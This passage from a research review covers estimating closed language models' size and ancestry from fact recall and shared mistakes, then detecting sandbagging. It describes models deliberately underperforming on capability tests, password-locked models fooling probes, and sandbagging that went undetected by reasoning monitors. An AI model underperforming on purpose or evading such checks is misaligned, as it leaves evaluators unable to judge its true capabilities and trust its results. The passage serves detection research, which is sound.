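| 1 | 0.934 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 0.920 | 1.5 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, almost never declines to answer. Of the questions in the hardest tiers that it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to 98% to 99%. Its estimated size is four times that of Claude Opus 4.7 with no penalty for wrong answers, and the same with a penalty of 1. The line fits the open models about equally well either way, so the fit doesn't show which penalty is right. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust.

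The reasoning setting can affect the size estimate as much as the penalty does. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the formula gives about 180 billion from its score without reasoning and 2.1 trillion from its score with reasoning.

### Estimating size from famous texts

Nikolić avoids most refusals by asking for a single word. The method uses texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Larger models memorise such texts more accurately. Nikolić gave each model passages of 4 to 24 words from 37 such texts and asked for the next word, with reasoning switched off. For every text and passage length, Nikolić tested 100 random positions, worded the request in five ways, and counted a position as correct if any wording produced the right word.

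This produces 222 accuracy figures for each model. Nikolić adds another 222 by subtracting the model's accuracy on obscure recent texts, which it is unlikely to have memorised. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of these figures that varies most between models, which reduces each model to one number, $z$. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense open models of 8 to 405 billion parameters:

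$$\hat N = 41.18\, e^{0.62 z}$$

The estimated size $\hat N$ is again in billions, and each additional unit of $z$ multiplies it by about 1.9. The curve explains 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. This check was easier than it sounds because some of the models are closely related. For example, when Nikolić left out Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B was still in the set.

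Nikolić didn't test distilled models separately, but the set includes Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which Google distilled. The method should work reasonably well on distilled models. He and colleagues found that distillation slows learning most where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, and a large teacher should assign a high probability to the next word of a famous line from *Hamlet*.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to measure. The curve underestimated the total size of 15 of the 16 that Nikolić tested, and it gave 198 billion parameters for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro instead of 1 trillion. Nikolić therefore treats half the estimate as a lower bound.

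A second lower bound comes from comparing the model with dense models of known size. Nikolić calculates the difference in accuracy between the two models on each of 37 texts, then reverses the signs of these differences in many combinations to see how often chance alone would produce so large a total. If the unknown model is significantly more accurate, it probably has at least as many parameters as the known one. Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds, which was between 11% and 86% of the true total parameter count for all 16 models.

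The next table compares the two methods on six closed models without reasoning. The figures in the first column for Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Haiku models come from putting their scores into Li's formula.

| Model | Li's estimate | Nikolić's estimate | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 572 billion | 405 billion |
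| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78 billion | 51 billion | 35 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 99 billion | 49 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 163 billion | 111 billion |

Four of Nikolić's six estimates fall outside Li's threefold band. Refusals could explain why the two disagree about Claude Sonnet 4, and why Haiku seems to shrink between versions by Li's method but grow by Nikolić's.

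Li's estimates for the OpenAI models are higher than Nikolić's. Guessing raises GPT-4.1's score on Li's questions, but Li's estimate for it stays above 1 trillion parameters even with a penalty for guessing. If the OpenAI models are mixtures of experts, Nikolić's estimates for them are probably too low. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, so outsiders can't tell which method is more accurate.

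Such disagreements about size are large enough to change whether a model appears to have a shortfall. Nikolić estimates that one of OpenAI's mini models has about 21 billion parameters, and quotes an estimate by Li of 137 billion. Li's trend line predicts a factual score of 45% at the smaller size and 58% at the larger. If the model scored 50%, it would be 5 points above trend by Nikolić's estimate and 8 points below it by Li's.

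### Shared wrong answers

An estimate of size says nothing about a model's ancestors. To look for those, Li compares the mistakes that two models make. Good models often give the same correct answer, but there are many plausible wrong years for the opening of an obscure bridge, so unrelated models should rarely pick the same one. For each pair of models, Li took the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers and calculated a hallucination similarity:

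$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{questions with the same wrong answer from both}}{\text{questions with a wrong answer from both}}$$

Refusals don't count as wrong answers. If both models answer 40 questions wrongly and give the same wrong answer to 14 of them, the similarity is 0.35.

Li takes a similarity of at least 0.30 as a sign that two models share the same weights, if their correct answers also overlap heavily. A value from 0.10 to 0.30 suggests a common ancestor or distillation. A value below 0.10 is typical of models that different companies trained independently, and Li takes it as a sign of a new training run when both models come from one company. Li set these thresholds by comparing close siblings, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro at 0.56, with pairs from different companies, whose median similarity is zero. Li didn't derive the thresholds from known teachers and students.

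| Pair of models | Questions both got wrong | Similarity | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 0.89 | Common ancestor |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 0.10 | Common ancestor |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 0.09 | New training run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15 | 0.00 | New training run |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 48 | 0.02 | New training run |
| GPT-5 and Grok-4 | 21 | 0.38 | Needs follow-up |
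| GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 | 22 | 0.32 | Needs follow-up |

Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as an update to the training of Opus 4, so Li's interpretation of that pair is probably right. Most of Li's other interpretations depend on very few answers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the same wrong answer to about 7 of 69 questions, and one fewer match would have put them below the threshold. One more match between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would have put them above it.

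A similarity of zero can also be weak evidence. If two related models had a true similarity of 0.10, they would still have no matches in 15 questions about 21% of the time. The evidence is even weaker for models that often refuse, because they leave fewer wrong answers to compare. Li therefore calls the individual findings suggestive.

If the findings are right, version numbers are a poor guide to a model's lineage. Li found a similarity below 0.10 between each version and the next from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which could mean that OpenAI trained each version from scratch or that it substantially changed the existing model. DeepSeek's V3, V3.1 and V3.2 models had similarities of 0.23 and 0.33 from one version to the next, consistent with further training of the same model. An evaluator who assumes that a new version has the same size and training compute as the previous one could therefore be wrong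 about OpenAI's models even if that assumption is right for DeepSeek's.

Li also compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies and found a similarity of at least 0.20 in a small number. The clearest case is Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which scored between 0.36 and 0.50 against GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max. Li says this would fit heavy training on text generated by several other models.

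Shared mistakes don't identify the teacher, however. Llama 3.1 70B resembled many other companies' models, including Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li's preferred explanation is that developers often used the Llama model to generate training text in 2024. Two models can also pick up the same mistake from a third model's text or from the same incorrect web page. GPT-5 and Grok-4 shared about eight wrong answers, which is more than coincidence would normally produce but too few to show that one learned from the other.

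The test could also miss real distillation. If the teacher spreads its probability over several founding years, a student that matches those probabilities has no single wrong answer to copy. Training on teacher-generated text could pass on particular mistakes, but only if the text mentioned the facts being tested. Li's data include Gemma 2 2B and its 27-billion-parameter teacher, so researchers could try the test on a known pair.

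### Tests for inherited weights

Other tests start with a suspect model and a candidate parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives both models the same short random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. The prompts avoid obvious continuations such as "to be or not to", which nearly every model would complete the same way. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares the suspect with a set of control models too. It identifies the suspect as a descendant of the candidate only if the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

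In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the candidate on 400 and with the closest control on 300. The difference of 10 percentage points is nearly five times its standard error of about 2 points, so it is strong evidence. If the suspect agreed with the candidate on only 320, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A model may have several ancestors, for example when one company fine-tunes a model and another fine-tunes the result. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore look for a set of ancestors. They measure the distance between the suspect model's outputs and those of each candidate. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than the rest, they add it to the set of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the remaining candidates until none stands out in this way.

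Qiu and colleagues prove that, given enough prompts and certain statistical conditions, this procedure misses a true ancestor no more often than a rate the user chooses. The guarantee doesn't limit false positives in the same way. Unrelated models are rarely all equally distant from the suspect, and with enough prompts even a slightly closer one could stand out. This caused little trouble in their experiments, where the set contained 2.1 models on average when 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors.

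The third test, like Li's comparison of wrong answers, uses mistakes. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and select 40 that the candidate parent gets wrong. They prefer questions where the parent chooses the same wrong option with high confidence, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model usually chooses a different one. They then ask the suspect each question with the options in four different orders and count how often it chooses the parent's wrong option.

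The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B matched the parent's choice on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which comes from the same company but has different origins, matched it on only 10, the number expected from random guessing. Selecting the questions requires the parent's probabilities, so outsiders can't use Stemma when the candidate parent is itself closed.

| Test | Models tested | Main result | Distilled models |
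|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Over 600, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% of the reported descendants were real, and the test found 80–90% of all descendants | Not a stated target |
| Qiu and colleagues | 455, with up to 3 billion parameters | Found both ancestors among 50 candidates in 96% of cases | Not named in the definition of descent |
| Stemma | 56, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Found 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones | Six, matched to their starting weights |

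These figures come from different sets of models, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Zhang and colleagues compared Stemma with the next-token test on their own set of models. They measured how often a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, where chance is 50%. When they sent plain text to every model, the next-token test reached 98.8% and Stemma 96.5%. When they used each model's recommended format, which for most chat models adds hidden instructions around the question, the next-token test fell to 55.6% while Stemma stayed at 96.7%. An evaluator who can only reach a model through a chat service could therefore get almost no information from the next-token test.

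All three tests look mainly for inherited weights, but a student can start from random weights or from another company's model. One of the six distilled models in Stemma's set started as Mistral 7B and, according to its name, learned from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Stemma counts it as related to Mistral 7B and unrelated to the Qwen models in the set, so detecting the influence of a Qwen-based teacher would have counted as an error. The set includes no pruned models, so how well the test works on them is unknown. A pruned model keeps some of its parent's weights, which should help, but heavy retraining might change many of its answers.

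Some researchers have tried to identify a model's teacher directly. Li cites a 2025 method by Shi and colleagues that requires both the student's weights and access to the teacher, so it doesn't work on a closed student. Li also cites a method that checks how the student routes tokens for traces of a mixture-of-experts teacher. Its developers report an accuracy above 94%, and they have a version for models that outsiders can only query.

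### Accusations of undisclosed copying

Provenance tests can have legal consequences, since many licences restrict what others may do with a model. Qiu and colleagues mention earlier reports that some supposedly independent models may have been fine-tuned versions of existing ones. They also use their test to help developers defend themselves against false claims that their models were derived from others.

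Even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if real copying is rare. Suppose an investigator uses Stemma on 10,000 pairs of models, of which 100 are related. At the rates in the table, it would flag about 88 of the related pairs and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated ones, so more than half of the flagged pairs would be unrelated. The 1% false positive rate is also uncertain, because it corresponds to only about 7 of the 672 unrelated pairs in the study. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a Stemma score as the only basis for a claim, and recommend checking it against development records, licences and other technical evidence.

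An accusation of distillation is harder to prove than one of copying weights. A student trained on a competitor's answers need not contain any of the competitor's weights, and two models may give similar answers because both were trained on the same web text. The accuser's records could be better evidence if they showed that one customer had collected enough answers to train a model. The accused company could respond with its training data and earlier versions of its model. Outsiders usually have none of this evidence, so they should calculate the residual of an unexpectedly low score for each plausible size and parent, without treating any one result as established.

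## Telling a compressed model from one that underperforms on purpose

Suppose an evaluator knows the size and parent of a model that scores 12 points below the trend on a test of dangerous abilities. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether compression removed the abilities or the model is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). To find out, the evaluator has to check which questions the model fails, whether its answers change with the circumstances, and how much training it takes to raise the score.

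### What each explanation predicts

| | If compression caused the loss | If the model is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts and long tasks | The loss grows with rarity and length | The loss depends on the consequences of a high score |
| Hazardous questions and equally hard harmless ones | The losses are equal | The loss is larger where a high score has consequences |
| Signs of being tested | They make no difference | The score falls when the model recognises a test |
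| Further training | The score recovers slowly | The score recovers after very little training |

In an invented example, two models each answer 200 questions about hazardous chemistry and 200 equally hard questions about harmless chemistry. The first scores 48% on the hazardous questions and 50% on the harmless ones. The second scores 31% and 50%. With this many questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the first model's gap could easily be chance. The second model's gap of 19 points is unlikely to be chance, and sandbagging is one possible explanation.

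### Rare facts and hazardous topics

If a model's performance drops more on rarer facts and longer tasks, that is only weak evidence that it was compressed. Smaller models fail on rare facts and long tasks, so a model that underperforms on purpose could show the same pattern by imitating one.

Compression can also look like sandbagging. The details that matter for building a weapon are probably rarer in training text than most exam material, so a compressed model that has lost rare facts may do worse on hazardous questions even if it isn't underperforming on purpose. The harmless questions used for comparison therefore have to cover equally obscure facts. An evaluator could choose harmless questions that other models of the same size answer correctly about as often as the hazardous ones.

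Developers can also deliberately keep a model ignorant of hazardous topics by filtering them out of its training data. A student trained on its teacher's written answers may have the same gap if the teacher refused to answer hazardous questions. In both cases the model does worse mainly on hazardous topics, as a sandbagging model would, but a little training should not restore knowledge that the model never had.

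Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that shallow unlearning may leave a dangerous ability in place and accidentally teach the model to sandbag. Such a model could recover the ability quickly with training, as a sandbagging model would, even though it never had a motive to underperform.

A student could also copy deliberate failures from its teacher. Suppose a teacher gives wrong answers about chemistry on purpose, and a developer trains a new student on those answers from random weights. The student really lacks the knowledge that the teacher withheld. A student made by pruning the teacher might instead keep both the knowledge and the habit of hiding it, so brief training should help it much more than it would help the new student. This hypothetical case shows that a model's pattern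 of losses can come from its teacher's deliberate underperformance, even when the model itself isn't underperforming on purpose.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers models that sandbag on safety work, such as reviewing code for security flaws. Such a model could do its best on every chemistry question, including hazardous ones, and still fail to report the security flaws it finds. A human or a weaker model usually checks safety work without an answer key, so there may be no reliable score from which to calculate a residual.

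### Signs of a test and the consequences of a high score

An evaluator can ask the same question once as a formal exam item and once as a casual request. A compressed model that has lost the knowledge should fail both times, whereas a sandbagging model might answer only the casual version correctly. Wording also affects the scores of models that aren't sandbagging, so the evaluator has to check how much those scores change between the two versions.

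Small models may be less likely to notice that they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the internal signal distinguishing tests from ordinary use grows with model size, following a power law. That makes sandbagging somewhat less plausible in a very small student than in its teacher. But a model can have this signal without acting on it, and a model trained to underperform everywhere doesn't need to recognise a test.

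The evaluator can also keep the questions the same and change the stated consequences. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave models harmless data-analysis questions but described them as a test of the ability to falsify research. Each model was told that it had already answered 10 questions correctly and would lose some of its capabilities if it answered any more correctly. A model that had lost the ability to analyse data would score the same with or without this threat. A drop in score shows that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it did so on any earlier test.

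A multiple-choice score far below chance can also be a sign that a model is underperforming on purpose. A model that guesses at random on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and would score 12 or lower only about once in 1,000 tests. A score that low suggests that the model can identify the correct answers and is avoiding them. It could also result from common misconceptions, if the questions include them as options.

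This test can miss deliberate failure because it requires scores below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), researchers told models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to underperform, but the models' scores did not fall below chance. Llama instead chose option E 21 percentage points more often. In this experiment, a shift towards one letter was a better sign of deliberate underperformance than the number of correct answers, though larger models may behave differently.

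Asking a model whether it sandbags is unreliable too. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested models not known to sandbag on 11 such questions. Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on 6 of them and Llama 3.3 70B on 3, while Gemma 3 27B and two OpenAI models never did.

### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested detection methods in a contest. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbagging ones without knowing how the red team had made them. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them.

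The red team made both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama 3.3 70B. It trained them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, so that it could use the password to confirm that they still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak only on a cybersecurity test. The red team also gave some models odd habits to confuse the blue team. The percentages below are the blue team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

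| Model | What it was | Before training | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%. It classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, both fewer than coin tosses would get on average. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the rules probably led the blue team to exaggerate its probabilities, but the team's first report recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

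### Black-box tests and Yew's false shortfall

Black-box tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. The blue team read transcripts, used automated tools to search them for suspicious mistakes, and tried prompts that might raise a sandbagging model's score. Cedar passed these tests because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model. In an earlier practice game, the blue team caught a simpler sandbagging model that made obviously intentional mistakes.

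Ordinary mistakes by honest models often looked deliberate. When Baobab scored 49.9% on a science test, an automated tool suggested that it might be aiming for 50% to avoid suspicion. Changing the prompt raised some honest models' scores as much as it raised Cedar's, even when the new prompt was irrelevant, such as a Bible verse. The blue team correctly became suspicious of Oak's performance on one test after a prompt raised its score by 8 points, but it could not reliably tell this gain from the gains in honest models.

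Yew, an honest model, is the closest case in the game to a false residual. Its extra layers increased its parameter count without changing its answers, and the blue team found its repeated failures suspicious partly because they expected a more capable model. If the padding had made Yew look like a 70-billion-parameter model, it would have fallen about 15 points below Li's trend line for factual questions. Cedar, which really had 70 billion parameters, would have had about the same shortfall if it had sandbagged by imitating an 8-billion-parameter model on those questions.

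Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the model the blue team was using as its trusted reference. Knowing this would have cleared Yew of underperforming on purpose, but the rules didn't allow the team to work out where any model came from. Provenance tests that compare outputs might have been misleading for Cedar, since it had learned to give the smaller model's answers. An evaluator with the weights could instead check whether removing a layer changes anything.

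### Tests inside the model

The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. The probes gave Cedar higher scores on many tests, and those scores fell when the red team later supplied the password. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, partly because Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. The probes didn't work at all on Oak.

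How well probes work seems to depend heavily on the model and the kind of deception. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites a study by Natarajan and colleagues that found both effects. The results from the game also don't show how probes would respond to a compressed model, since none of the five models was compressed.

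### One correct demonstration

When training was allowed, the blue team fine-tuned models on one correct solution to a task from the relevant test, written by a Claude model. This restored Cedar's full performance on each test they tried, with the largest gains where Cedar had been sandbagging most. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's cybersecurity test, but Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration raised Oak's score there by about 35 points.

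Improvement after a little training on worked answers is strong evidence that a model already had the abilities being tested, especially factual knowledge. A worked answer about one town's founding year doesn't contain any other town's, so a model that improves on hundreds of such questions must have known the answers already. A pruned model usually needs far more training to recover, and the pruned Llama that Shrestha and colleagues retrained regained only part of its mathematics score.

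But a large gain doesn't show that the model was hiding its ability. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions from one demonstration, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. A demonstration can teach an honest model the expected answer format, or encourage it to answer when it would otherwise decline. Nemotron Nano 2, which declined many of Li's questions, might gain this way without learning any facts.

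The size of the gain from training can also be misleading. Oak's password raised its cybersecurity score by only 13 points, so the 35-point gain overstated how much Oak had been underperforming on purpose. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration because their opponent always made the same moves, so they only had to repeat the winning game.

The blue team kept the version of each model with the largest gain, which favours lucky results. On a test of 100 questions where a model's true score is 50%, the best of ten independent measurements would average almost 8 points too high. Successive versions of one model give similar answers, so the real bias would be smaller. An evaluator could avoid this bias by using one set of questions to choose the version and another to measure its gain.

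Training on one test did not always reveal sandbagging on another. A demonstration from the science test raised Cedar's cybersecurity score by 17 points, but training on other tests did not raise Oak's. The evaluator therefore needs correct examples from the test where the model may be sandbagging, and these may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

Training could fail to restore the performance of a more capable sandbagger. Such a model might perform well only while it detects that it is in training, or avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that choose to sandbag.

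Two of the researchers, Taylor and Bloom, add in a commentary that the game's sandbagging models may have been unrealistically hard to detect, because they had learned when to underperform and didn't need to reason about it. A model that had to work this out might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models sandbagged undetected 16% to 36% of the time, even though a monitor read their reasoning.

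### Noise injection

An earlier method seemed to offer a simpler answer. In 2024, Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights and measured the effect on their scores. Noise usually makes an honest model worse, but it sometimes improved a sandbagging model, presumably because it disrupted the underperformance more than the underlying ability. They measured this with an improvement ratio:

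$$\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without added noise}}$$

Taylor and colleagues tested a variant of this method after the game. For models told in a prompt to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. For Cedar and Oak, it averaged 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed normally. A model that starts at 50% would reach about 55% with the first ratio and 52% with the second. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the individual results overlapped too much to classify a model reliably.

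The method also takes a lot of compute, because the evaluator has to repeat each test at many noise levels and with many random seeds. It still provides useful clues, but the early hope that a score rising under noise would identify a sandbagging model hasn't held up.

### Residuals and patterns of answers

No published study appears to have tested whether residuals from a scaling trend can detect sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* lists five approaches to detection, and none of them uses a scaling trend. The closest work, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compares a model's answers with those expected from its overall ability. It gives the probability that a model passes an item as

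$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the sigmoid function.

In an invented example, a model with ability θ = 0 answers an easy item (difficulty $b$ = −2) and a hard one ($b$ = 2), both with discrimination $a$ = 1. It has an 88% chance of passing the easy item and a 12% chance of passing the hard one. It therefore has a 78% chance of passing only the easy item and a 1.4% chance of passing only the hard one. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, so the score alone can't distinguish them. A *person-fit* statistic can, because it measures how unlikely the whole pattern of answers is.

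Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They set the threshold of the person-fit test so that it flagged 10% of ordinary models. The test detected 90% of runs where the caution applied only to one category of harm and 97% of those where it depended on a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those where it applied to every item. Comparing each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model detected 84% of the runs with uniform caution, and the two tests together detected 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

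These figures don't apply to hidden abilities, because the benchmark measures whether models refuse harmful requests. A prompt led the models to appear safer than usual, not less capable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that models trained to sandbag may be harder to detect.

Comparing a model's score with an earlier estimate also gives a residual, but one measured from the model's own past result instead of a scaling trend, so it doesn't require knowing the model's size or training compute. A new compressed variant has no past result, though, and its parent's can't be used instead, because a lower score than the parent's could come from either compression or deliberate underperformance. A person-fit test might also flag a student model that isn't underperforming on purpose. If the student kept its mathematical ability but lost factual knowledge, it could fail easy factual questions while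 solving hard problems.

### How much a flag means

As with provenance tests, most flags from a residual test would be false if sandbagging were rare. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and the test flags 16 of them (80%). It also flags 196 of the 980 honest models (20%), because evaluators don't know the models' sizes or teachers. If they did, the test would flag only about 20 honest models (2%).

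| | Lineage unknown | Lineage known |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models flagged | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Honest models flagged | 196 of 980 | About 20 of 980 |
| Chance that a flagged model is sandbagging | 7.5% | 45% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is sandbagging | 0.5% | 0.4% |

With better information about lineage, a flagged model is six times as likely to be sandbagging, even if the test detects sandbagging no better than before. It is still slightly more likely to be honest than not. The real rates are unknown, and nobody has shown that lineage information would remove nine tenths of the false flags. Multiple-choice tests would still add scatter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* explains that the way these tests are scored obscures the relationship between scale and performance.

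Knowing a model's lineage could also lead evaluators to miss sandbagging. An evaluator who learns that a model is a pruned student may expect a lower score and stop investigating. If this cut the share of sandbagging models flagged from 80% to 40%, and the rate of false flags stayed the same, the chance that a flagged model is sandbagging would fall from 45% to 29%.

A second test helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose that an evaluator gives every flagged model one correct demonstration, and that 90% of sandbagging models but only 20% of honest ones then improve sharply. If the two tests' errors were independent, a sharp improvement would raise the probability that a flagged model is sandbagging from 7.5% to 27%, or from 45% to 79%. But an honest model that answers in the wrong format may both fall below the trend and improve after one demonstration,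 so the actual probabilities would probably be lower.

An ordinary residual doesn't rule out sandbagging either. On a test with the same scatter as Li's, a model whose true ability is 5 points above the line could underperform by 13 points, as much as Oak did, and still fall within the normal range of 8 points either side of the line. The example gives unflagged models a low chance of sandbagging mainly because it assumes that sandbagging is rare.

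A negative residual is a reason to test a model further, but evaluators can't tell from the residual alone whether the model is sandbagging. They should also try matched harmless questions, vary the stated consequences and, where possible, train the model on a correct demonstration. When deciding whether to release a model, its score after training matters more than the explanation for its original score, because the later score is a better estimate of what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend training to remove sandbagging even when evaluators can't detect it.

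Outside testers, however, often lack the access needed to train a model. Detection also remains important because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways, according to *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study. Restoring a model's score would not show whether it had been hiding its ability on purpose.
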